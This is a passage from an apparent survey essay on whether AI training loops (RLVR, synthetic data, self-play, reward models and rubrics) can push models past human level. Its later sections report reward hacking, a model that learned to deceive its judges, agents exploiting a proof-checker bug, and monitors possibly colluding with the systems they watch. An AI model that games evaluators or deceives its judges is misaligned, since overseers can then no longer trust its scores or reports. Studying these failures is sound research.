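Studies of models' internal activity have not settled the dispute. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes which outputs a model favours but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. It takes this as evidence that RLVR builds new reasoning behaviour, but the features may have been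 present at the start and too weak to detect.

Higher accuracy doesn't always mean better reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured how much its answers depended on the working it wrote. For 19 of them, this dependence fell. On puzzles where the working mattered little, training the model to answer directly produced similar gains in accuracy. A rising score may therefore reflect a shortcut instead of a longer chain of valid steps.

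### When reinforcement learning moves the boundary

The studies agree that ordinary RLVR, run for a few hundred steps on a fixed set of problems, mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already find occasionally. Even Chen and colleagues, who dispute Yue and colleagues' conclusion, accept that most updates do this.

Longer training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a 2025 study called ProRL trained a small model for over 2,000 steps and found that it could then solve some problems the starting model had failed even with extensive sampling. The gains continued on some difficult programming tasks and on some tasks unlike those in training, but levelled off on others, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

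*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile this with the finding that later passes over the same problems reduce a model's range. RLVR tends to rely on features the base model already has, so the model improves most on easy problems. Learning from hard problems can widen its range, but it then forgets how to solve some easy ones. This forgetting hides the gains on tasks the model has trained on heavily, but the model forgets less on unfamiliar tasks, so the gains are visible there.

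Reinforcement learning can therefore take a language model beyond what its base model could do with any realistic sampling budget. This happens when practice on problems the model can already solve brings harder ones within reach. Otherwise, reinforcement learning needs help from search, generated variants or a teacher. How far this can go is much less certain, because the experiments in the pass@k dispute used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and often 8 billion or fewer, while laboratories have trained far larger models with far more reinforcement learning.

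Even if Yue and colleagues were right about every model, reinforcement learning would be limited to the range of problems the base model can already solve, which is not the same as human level. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 10% of the training problems in one attempt and 67% in 256, so it could improve a great deal before reaching that limit. A larger base model might solve a problem beyond any person's ability once in a thousand attempts. Training could teach it to solve that problem reliably, provided that correct solutions can be recognised. Problems that the base model never solves are harder. Learning to solve them depends on intermediate problems, and people have written few of those beyond the level of the best human experts.

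## Training on data and tasks that models make themselves

If people have written too little text and too few hard problems to keep improving models, models could write their own. The first well-known experiments suggested that training on their output would make models worse, but later work found that the effect depends on what happens to the output before the next model trains on it.

### Model collapse

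*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) studies series of models in which each learns from the previous one's output. In what the paper calls model collapse, rare content disappears first, and later models converge on a narrow range of outputs that bears little resemblance to the original data.

The main cause is that each model learns from a finite sample. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain rare disease, and each model learns from 1,000 documents written by its predecessor. There is a 37% chance that none mentions the disease. A model that copied the frequencies in its sample exactly would then never mention it, and neither would its successors. Chance can also make a rare topic more common for a while, but a topic that has vanished can't come back. In this simple case, Shumailov and colleagues prove that the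 series always ends with a model that produces the same output every time. Real networks also introduce errors because they can't represent every distribution and because training doesn't find the best possible fit.

The effect was milder in the experiment on language models than in the theory. Shumailov and colleagues further trained a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles. They had it write continuations of those articles, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated this for several generations. Later models made more errors on real articles and sometimes wrote text that the first model would never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly. The method for choosing continuations favoured the most probable ones, which would itself have removed some of the rare text.

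### Keeping the human data

In that experiment's harsher version, each new dataset replaced the old one. Developers have no reason to delete their human text, however. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with accumulating it, which means adding each generation's output to everything that came before. They trained small language models on simple children's stories. When new stories replaced old ones, the loss on the original stories rose with each generation. When stories accumulated, the loss stayed level or fell slightly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data in this test was synthetic.)

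They also derived the difference exactly for linear regression, where a model fits a weighted sum of d inputs to T noisy examples per round. With noise of variance σ², the test error after n rounds is

replacing: σ²d / (T − d − 1) · n

accumulating: σ²d / (T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After 100 rounds, replacing the data has multiplied the original error by 100, while accumulating it has multiplied the error by 1.63. With accumulation, the multiplier never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total and its noise matters less. The multiplier also never falls below 1, so in this model, keeping the human data limits the growth in error but doesn't reduce error below its original level.

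Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one series of image models, the error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had levelled off. Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation study, considers the catastrophic scenarios easy to avoid, but he and his colleagues take the loss of rare data seriously.

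Theoretical results on model collapse are mixed. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, find that forgetting takes a long time in simple distributions if each round has many samples. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data protects sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models collapse anyway. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026) still calls collapse inevitable for models that train only on synthetic data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (September 2026) reports that a small fixed share of real data does not seem to be enough, and leaves open how much is needed.

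Evidence from larger training runs is more encouraging. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over a thousand models of up to 3 billion parameters. Some of the training data was web text that a language model had rewritten in clearer prose or as questions and answers. With large datasets, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on textbook chapters that the language model wrote from scratch was clearly worse. *BeyondWeb* (2025) claims that its synthetic data makes training up to 7.7 times faster than open web data does.

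These gains help with the shortage of text, but they are little evidence about whether models can pass human level, since a rewritten page contains mostly what the original did. Kang and colleagues also studied only a single round, so their results don't show what happens when the next model rewrites the rewritten pages.

### Spending compute to improve the data

A model can learn more from its own output if something makes that output better than what it would normally write. The developer has the model sample many answers, search or reason at length, keeps the better results, and trains the next model to produce them directly. The next model then starts from a higher level, and the process repeats. Genewein and colleagues compare this with AlphaZero, whose network learned to imitate its own search:

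| Step | AlphaZero | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | The network's probabilities for each move | The model's ordinary answers |
| Extra computation | Tree search before every move | Many samples, search or long reasoning |
| Check | The rules of the game | A known answer, a test, a proof checker, or another model's opinion |
| Distillation | Training on the moves that the search preferred | Training on the answers that passed |
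| New tasks | Each game leads to new positions | Somebody or something must supply new problems |

The language-model loop is weaker at the last step, and at the check whenever no exact test exists. A mistaken check does more harm than it might seem to, because the loop keeps returning to it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed this for linear regression. Their verifier has its own estimate θ_c of the true parameters θ*. It only accepts or rejects each synthetic example, depending on whether the example is roughly consistent with θ_c. After k rounds of training on accepted examples, the model's parameters θₖ satisfy

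E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ · E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + noise

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.8, ten rounds shrink the first term to about 1% of its starting value, and the noise dies away if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. The model therefore ends up at θ_c, the verifier's view, whatever the truth is. A perfect verifier leads it to the truth. A slightly biased one improves it at first, but the gains then level off and may reverse.

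Yi and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small image model trained to draw digits from only 500 examples. In each round, a verifier kept the most realistic 10% of the model's drawings of each digit. After 40 rounds, the model scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the drawings got worse. But the best verifier had itself been trained on the 60,000 real images, so the loop transferred knowledge the verifier already had. With weaker verifiers, the gains leveled off earlier or the model got worse.

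According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), some experiments have found that a verified subset of synthetic data trains a better model than the full human-written dataset. The result for biased verifiers matters most for surpassing human level, because a loop that filters its output by human opinion will tend towards that opinion, including its errors. A correct proof checker has no such bias and can keep accepting proofs that no person would have found.

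### The generation–verification gap

Often there is no outside verifier, and the model has to judge its own answers. This can work if judging is easier than answering, as it is for a crossword. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave this idea a formal definition. Let J(f) be the average score of a model f on some task, and let û(x, y) be the grade that a verifier g gives to answer y on question x. The grades change how much each answer counts:

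f_w(y|x) ∝ f(y|x) · w(û(x, y))

In the simplest case the weight w is 1 for grades above a threshold and 0 for the rest, so f_w is the model's output with the rejected answers removed. The generation–verification gap is the resulting improvement:

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f)

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. If training on the filtered answers loses at most ε in accuracy, the next model improves by at least gap − ε.

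Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and its own check accepts 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, it keeps 32 correct ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the kept answers are correct, a gap of 24 points over the model's original accuracy. A new model is then trained to write only the kinds of answers that passed. If the check is consistent, it accepts everything the new model writes, so the gap falls to zero and accuracy stays at 64%. The remaining mistakes are the ones the check can't detect. If the check had instead accepted wrong answers at random, another round of filtering would have removed more of them.

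Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from several families by drawing 128 answers to each question. For the Qwen-2 models, the gaps in percentage points were as follows (for trivia, the larger of two measurements):

| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
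| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Models of every size are barely better at checking trivia answers than at giving them, because recognising the right answer to a factual question takes the same knowledge as giving it. This kind of loop can't teach a model facts it never learned. The smaller models gained nothing from it on Sudoku, apparently because they couldn't check a grid reliably, even though checking one is far easier than filling it in.

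On mathematics problems, larger models gained more from grading their own answers. Song and colleagues measured this with the relative gap, which divides the improvement by the room left for it, so going from 90% to 95% counts as one half. With a suitable way of asking for grades, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute. Some of the smallest models had a zero or negative gap. When one model graded another's answers, the gap was larger if the grader was stronger and smaller if the answering model was stronger, because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot.

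However, when the loop was repeated on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds, about as quickly for a model with 72 billion parameters as for one with 7 billion. The models' answers also became less varied. As in much of the work on RLVR, the models solved more problems when given a few attempts but fewer when given many. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones. These were base models from 2024 or earlier, and today's reasoning models check their work at much greater length, so the number of rounds may well differ now.

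A model can also use a majority vote among its own answers as its verifier. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) finds that on three test sets, the majority answer from n samples is correct more often than a single sample. As with lowering the temperature, training can capture this gain only once per question, so the model needs new questions to keep improving.

### Models that set their own problems

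In language-model self-play, a challenger writes problems and a solver tries to answer them. Both usually start as copies of the same model. The challenger's reward depends on difficulty, because the solver learns only from problems it gets right only some of the time. As the solver improves, the challenger has to find harder problems, which gives the solver something like AlphaZero's steadily improving opponent.

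Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses tasks based on short computer programs. For example, the solver might see a program and its output and have to find an input that produces that output. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes how the system runs the code both to check solutions and to judge whether a task is learnable. If the solver succeeds on a fraction s of its attempts, the challenger receives a reward of 1 − s, or nothing if s is 0 or 1.

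A challenger can set problems that it couldn't solve itself by starting from the answer. For example, it can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors. This partly answers the worry that nobody can write practice problems beyond the level of the best human experts. But getting good at problems built this way may not help with questions whose answers nobody knows.

R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, sets mathematics questions in ordinary language. It has no code to run, so the solver's most common answer serves as the label. If a fraction p of the solver's answers agree with the majority, the challenger earns

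1 − 2 · |p − ½|

with a penalty for repeating similar questions. The reward is 1 when half of the answers agree and only 0.2 when 90% do. So the challenger earns most for questions on which the majority is least trustworthy. A question can also split the vote because it is badly worded, in which case there may be no right answer to learn.

Both systems improved their models. Zhao and colleagues reported a gain of about 10 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over coding and mathematics tests. Huang and colleagues reported a gain of about 6.5 points on mathematics tests for a 4-billion-parameter model after three rounds. But over those rounds, the accuracy of R-Zero's labels fell from 79% to 63%. The questions got harder faster than the solver learned to answer them, and a loop can't go on for long if its labels keep getting worse.

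"Zero data" is also a slightly misleading name for these methods. It means that no person supplied problems or answers for this stage of training. The models had already learned mathematics and programming from human text, so unlike AlphaZero, they did not start from nothing.

Many newer systems bring in more information from outside the loop or make better use of past rounds. *Learning What to Practice* reviews some of them, including SPICE, which takes its questions and reference answers from documents, and R-Few, which uses a set of labelled examples. The paper's own method records why the solver keeps failing and writes new questions aimed at those causes. In *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026), a challenger looks for tasks at the edge of the solver's ability, and a verifier gives the solver credit for more than the final answer. *G-Zero* (2026) extends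 self-play to open-ended writing, but notes that robust filtering is still essential because unconstrained training on synthetic output risks collapse. Several of these designs add a source of information that the original loop lacked, which suggests that a model's own votes were not enough to sustain the loop.

### Is the data wall only a friction?

Training runs may use up the supply of public human text within a few years. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues conclude that this "data wall" may turn out to be "a friction but not a fundamental blocker". They accept that naive training on a model's own output leads to a plateau or worse, but they expect that developers could use search and long reasoning to produce data slightly better than a model's normal output, then train the next model on it. Millions of people using the systems would produce more such data, and simulators could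 produce experience for as long as there is compute to run them. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, for example, learned from a very large set of computer-generated tasks that it faced alongside other agents.

The conclusion is only that data generation may keep pace if progress comes mainly from scaling up compute and models. This is plausible as a claim about the amount of data. Rewriting web text produces more training data from human writing, accumulating data avoids the worst forms of collapse, and checkable tasks provide as many new examples as a laboratory has the resources to generate.

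It is less convincing as a claim about content. Extra samples and reasoning barely improved performance on trivia questions, and a model cannot use them to learn the result of an experiment that nobody has run. A simulator can produce new results, but only about a world whose rules someone has written down or a model has learned.

Genewein and colleagues also write that today's models plateau fairly quickly when given more compute for each answer. This limits how much the data can improve in any one round. AlphaZero got around a similar limit by repeating the process, but a language model can do so only while its verifier can still distinguish better answers from worse ones. Their paper lists the "evaluation problem" as a separate bottleneck, and says that improvement may stall or degenerate without feedback that keeps up with increasingly capable systems. For self-generated data, the two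 bottlenecks are hard to separate, because a laboratory that can generate unlimited answers still has to know which to keep.

Exact checks can fail too. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. If the next model had been trained on the accepted proofs, it would have learned the trick as a method of proof.

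## Fields where no automatic check exists

Most fields have no check as good as even a buggy proof checker. A self-improvement loop needs a check that is cheap enough to run millions of times and fast enough not to hold up training. It must also be accurate and complete, covering everything that matters about an answer. Go meets all these requirements. The table orders other fields roughly by how much of AlphaZero's loop would still work in them.

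| Field | Usual check | Time per check | What AlphaZero had that the field lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Proof checker | Seconds | An endless supply of suitable new problems |
| Competition mathematics | Known answer | Under a second | New problems without human help; the check also ignores the reasoning |
| Software | Automated tests | Seconds to hours | A complete check, since tests miss some bugs and most design flaws |
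| Chip design | Simulation, then a manufactured chip | Hours to months | An exact simulator that is cheap to run |
| Laboratory biology | Experiment | Days to months | Known rules that a computer can play out |
| Medicine | Clinical trial | Years | Freedom to make mistakes, as well as known rules |
| Business or military strategy | Success or failure | Months to years | The chance to replay the same situation |
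| Public policy | Later statistics | Years to decades | Agreement about who won, as well as the chance to replay |
| Writing | Readers' opinions | Minutes to hours | Any result apart from opinion |

The order is only rough because a check that is better in one respect can be worse in another. A reader can judge a short story in minutes while a drug trial takes years, but the trial's result is far more reliable.

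Some tasks that look open-ended do have a checkable result. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) gives the example of commerce, where a payment clears or a shipment arrives. Ding and Wang, who work for Alibaba, which runs online marketplaces, argue that such settings should train AI agents better than simulations or self-generated data do, and they propose experiments that could refute this. Their own arithmetic shows why a check at the end of a long task can be a poor training signal. If a purchase takes six steps, from finding a supplier to confirming delivery, and the websites involved respond correctly 90% of the time at each step, the whole purchase succeeds at the first attempt only 53% of the time. Many of the failures are unrelated to the agent's choices.

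### Models of human preference

Where no automatic check exists, developers usually train a second model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. This reward model gives each answer a score r. In the standard method, the difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. The language model then trains on new prompts and learns to write higher-scoring answers, so a limited number of human comparisons can supply millions of rewards.

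The reward model has only seen certain kinds of answer, however, and its predictions get worse as training moves the language model away from them. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Leo Gao and colleagues, who found that past a certain point, raising the reward model's score lowers the score from a more reliable "gold" reward model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem for language models that act as judges:

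score = true quality + bias + noise

The judge's biases include favoring long answers, flattery and answers that claim to be correct. As with voting, averaging several verdicts reduces the noise but not these biases. Suppose that one sampled answer in a hundred contains a real improvement worth one point, while half of the answers end with a confident summary that the judge overrates by half a point. Training will reinforce the summaries long before it reinforces the improvement, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

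### Written rubrics

A rubric makes the judge's job more specific by splitting a good answer into criteria, such as whether it warns that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy. If criterion k has weight wₖ, and gₖ is 1 when the judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = Σₖ wₖ · gₖ / Σₖ wₖ

An answer that meets the criteria worth 5 and 2 points but misses one worth 3 scores 0.7.

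Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far this can take a model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) to apply the rubrics. At regular intervals, a panel of three frontier models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. They counted a criterion as wrongly credited only if all three panel models rejected it.

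With the weak judge, the share of credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The model trained with this judge reached its best score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training reward was still rising. With the strong judge, between 15% and 28% of new credits were wrong, the share did not grow, and the HealthBench score was still improving when training ended. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit for half of a two-part criterion, in almost the same proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

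A better judge cannot make up for what the rubric leaves out. Using the rubrics, the panel preferred the medical model trained under the strong judge to the starting model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

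Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the answers got worse because about 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. The model would then have learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation. Language models also judged whether the answers got worse, and the researchers had checked these models' agreement with human experts only on individual criteria.

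Researchers have found partial fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the model never trains against quite the same target twice. A stronger judge scored the models up to 3% higher on a hard version of HealthBench and up to 7% higher on a test of research questions. *RubricArmor* instead fixes faults in the rubrics before training.

### Judges that reason

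A judge model that reasons before scoring might be harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by treating one capable model as the gold standard and training smaller judges to imitate its verdicts. Some judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. After training, the two kinds agreed with the gold standard about equally well on a fixed set of answers.

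The two kinds of judge produced very different results when used as sources of reward. Models trained against the immediate judges soon showed the usual pattern of rising training scores and falling gold-standard scores. Models trained against the reasoning judges reached very high gold-standard scores. One of them, with only 8 billion parameters, won about 90% of its comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public creative-writing benchmark, which placed it above several frontier models of the time.

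But when Liu and colleagues read the model's answers, they found that it had learned to deceive model judges, not to write well. The deceived judges included the stronger one that served as the gold standard and a different one that ran the benchmark. So a judge's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't predict how reliable it will be in training, and a second judge may not reveal the problem if both have the same weakness.

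### Rewards that need no labels

Other methods reward some property of the model's own output, such as its confidence or its agreement with a majority vote. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, reward the shape of the reasoning. Their program groups similar steps, such as planning or calculating, and draws a link between two groups whenever the model moves directly from one to the other. The reward is

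½ · C + 1 / (1 + L)

where C measures how often a group's neighbours also have links to one another, and L is the average number of links between two groups. If a response moves between all three pairs of three groups, C and L are both 1, and it earns the maximum reward of 1. A response that passes through four groups in a straight line earns about 0.38.

This formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. Training with it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on four mathematics tests from 64.5% to 72.2%, compared with 71.7% for training with the correct answers. The reported gains on WildBench, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, were 30% to 35%.

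The most likely explanation is that the model could already solve many of the problems, and the reward encouraged habits that tend to accompany correct solutions. There is no reason to expect this reward to take the model beyond what it already knows, because a wrong answer with well-connected reasoning receives the full reward.

### Forecasts and simulators

Later events can provide a reward that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p, the Brier score is a penalty of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Reporting the true probability gives the lowest penalty on average, so the score can keep rewarding improvement beyond human level.

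Scoring a forecast against a single outcome gives little information about the forecaster's skill. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected squared error of 0.21, and one who says 60% has an expected squared error of 0.22. It takes about 340 independent questions like this before the better forecaster's expected lead is twice its standard error. That is practical for forecasts of next week's prices, but a new pension system will never produce 340 independent results. Developers can avoid the wait by training on events that happened after a model's training text ends, but the supply of such questions is limited. Forecasts also can't show what would have happened under a different policy, which is usually what a government wants to know.

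Simulators can replay a situation under different policies, and Genewein and colleagues note that researchers have begun to build simulated societies out of language models. They also accept that nobody can simulate a new organism or complex weather precisely over long periods. A learner that trains extensively in an imperfect simulator tends to find plans that work only because of the simulator's errors. In a simulated society, the reaction to a new tax would be a language model's guess about how people react, so the reward would again come from a model's judgement.

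### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

If practice in mathematics and programming improved thinking in general, laboratories might not need a check in every field. The two ingredients of such training, the prompts and the reward, usually change together, which makes the evidence hard to interpret. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied them separately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 prompts at a time and obtained these scores, in per cent:

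| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, with an answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, with a reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 65.8 |
| Chat, with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 79.4 |

The jump from 26.5% to 64.2% is evidence for transfer, because the model practised only on mathematics problems with an automatic check. But a different model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects reached only 65.0%, so the benefit seems to level off early. Training on chat prompts with a reward model produced a much larger gain, and it improved mathematics performance almost as much as training on mathematics did. The automatic answer check was still the best reward for the hardest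 competition problems.

Part of the transfer may be less impressive than it looks, because a base model has not yet learned to respond to requests as an assistant does, and almost any reinforcement learning might teach it that. Arena-Hard also measures how often a language model rates the answer above one from an early version of GPT-4, and the deceptive 8-billion-parameter model did very well on a later version of the same benchmark. Yin and colleagues found that the gap between the methods remained after they corrected for length and formatting, but this correction doesn't remove every bias of the judge.

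Transfer is unreliable even between fields that both have automatic checks. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics helped with logic puzzles but often made models worse at programming, whereas the table shows a large programming gain. Training on code generally helped a model that had already learned to follow instructions, but it could make a base model's output on other tasks so rigid that an automatic grader failed to find the answer. The experiments used small models, none of them near expert level in an open-ended field, so they can't show whether transfer would take a system past that level.

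### Persuasion as a test case

AI has already beaten experts at persuasion, a field without a proof checker. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

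The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were given paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, while the AI systems moved them by about 13 points more. No individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI average. In the last experiment, people persuaded by an AI system gave a charity 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group did, while those persuaded by professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. Most of the effect on opinions had faded at a follow-up five to ten months later, but the AI systems' remaining effect was still larger.

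The study used general models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI without training any of them to persuade. It prompted them to follow a given strategy, mainly providing a lot of information. The models therefore exceeded expert level without a loop aimed at persuasion, at least in the experiments. However, their developers had already trained them with other kinds of reinforcement learning, and the study cannot separate the effect of that training from that of pretraining.

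The AI's advantage looks like human-level argument at superhuman speed, which would be possible even if imitating humans could never produce better-than-human arguments. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as debaters who had practised for eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and AI made about 37 claims per conversation when unrestricted and 12 when restricted.

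A developer could build a loop for persuasion, since asking people a question before and after a short conversation yields a score. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts, partly because someone could use transcripts marked with their results to train more persuasive models. Such a loop would not favour the truth, because false claims in the study were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false. In other fields too, an answer with many confident claims can win over human raters whether or not the claims are right.

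### The Evaluation Problem

These difficulties are all cases of the "evaluation problem" that Genewein and colleagues list among the bottlenecks. The feedback must be frequent, cover general ability and stay accurate when the work is better than any person's, and nobody yet knows how to provide it.

Developers currently test their judges against human judgement. The panel in the rubric experiments, for example, agreed with human graders about as well as human graders usually agree with one another. No such test is possible for answers that the best experts can't assess. People can often recognise a better answer than they could have written (the generation–verification gap), so human judgement could guide a system some distance past human level. Beyond that, experts couldn't tell a brilliant answer from one that only looks brilliant, and a reward based on their opinion would favour whichever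 was easier to produce.

Strong optimisation makes the problem worse, because evaluators mostly cover behaviour that their designers expected. A capable system that fails by ordinary means will try other approaches, including ones the evaluator doesn't cover. In 2026, groups of AI agents exploited faults in automated evaluators. Genewein and colleagues doubt that these were isolated accidents, because measuring general ability requires a lot of software, with many opportunities for error. They see a serious possibility that a lack of good evaluation will slow AI progress.

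Where no automatic check exists, developers could try two approaches. The first is to automate the creation of tests, for instance by having systems compete directly or set problems for one another. A contest can rank two systems that are both better than any person, but the blind spots of Go programs show that a highly ranked system can still make elementary mistakes. It is also unclear which set of contests would measure general intelligence. The second approach is to score systems on open-ended goals such as scientific progress. Progress on such goals is much harder to fake, but results come rarely and depend partly on luck, so a system would learn slowly from them.

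AI systems could also watch for cheating. In the case study where agents exploited a faulty proof checker, the researchers think the agents that objected could have contained the problem if they had been able to impose sanctions or alert a person. For this to work in general, the monitors would have to resist colluding with the systems they watch and being persuaded by them.

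## Human science as a precedent for exceeding inherited knowledge

Humanity started with no science and developed general relativity and quantum mechanics without a more knowledgeable teacher to correct its work. Newton learned from people who knew less physics than he eventually did, and Einstein learned from books that presented Newton's theory as settled. If human-level learners could go so far beyond the knowledge they inherited, a system that learns from human text might be able to do the same.

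The history of science rules out the simplest reason to expect a ceiling on AI, that students can't come to know more than their teachers. It also shows that science can progress without a judge who already understands more than the scientists do. But people got from Brahe to Einstein through centuries of building instruments, running experiments, arguing and training students, as well as reading. A language model in pretraining does none of this beyond learning from text.

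### Discovery as a set of habits

Optimists think discovery consists of ordinary skills that a learner can pick up. If Anyone Builds It argues that new insights are "built of mundane parts". A student can learn a teacher's ways of thinking and then apply them faster, more accurately or to a new purpose. For example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue outplayed its programmers by doing some of what they did, such as considering many possible continuations, much faster and more accurately.

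Scientific writing shows how scientists use analogies, test guesses and answer criticism. Kepler's 1609 book on Mars describes his failures at length. One of his circular models fitted most of Brahe's observations but was off by eight arcminutes in places, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon, and he gave it up. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with domestic breeding and reasoned by analogy from breeders' choices to selection in nature. A model that has to predict such texts benefits from learning these skills. It could then, in principle, apply them to questions those scientists never considered.

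The written record is biased, though, because papers mostly leave out failed attempts and readers remember the hunches that worked. Ian Leslie, in his newsletter *The Ruffian*, points out that great scientists often had deep convictions that guided their search, such as Faraday's Christian belief that apparently separate forces must have an underlying unity. Kepler was just as convinced, wrongly, that the five regular solids determined the spacing of the planets. A model could learn from text to have hunches like these, but it took observations to show which were right.

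### Cumulative culture

In 1993, Michael Tomasello and colleagues coined the term "ratchet effect" for how human knowledge builds up. As Sahin describes it, people faithfully pass on existing knowledge and skills and add innovations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that this process explains more of our species' success than individual intelligence does. His 2004 model shows how a population can surpass its teachers even if nobody understands why a technique works.

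Suppose that each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. The typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α. But the results vary, with a spread β, so a few learners do better than their teacher by luck. The average skill z̄ then changes in each generation by

Δz̄ = −α + β · (0.577 + ln N)

If α is 7 and β is 1, a group of 100 loses about 1.8 units of skill per generation, while a group of 10,000 gains about 2.8. The larger group produces more lucky errors, and the next generation copies the best of them.

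Everyone in this model learns by imitation, but the gain in skill depends on choosing the best person to copy. If learners copied a random person instead, the ln N term would disappear, and skill would fall by 6.4 units per generation regardless of group size. Learners have to judge who is most skilled, for example by noticing whose arrows fly straightest, and this selection makes the process a self-improvement loop.

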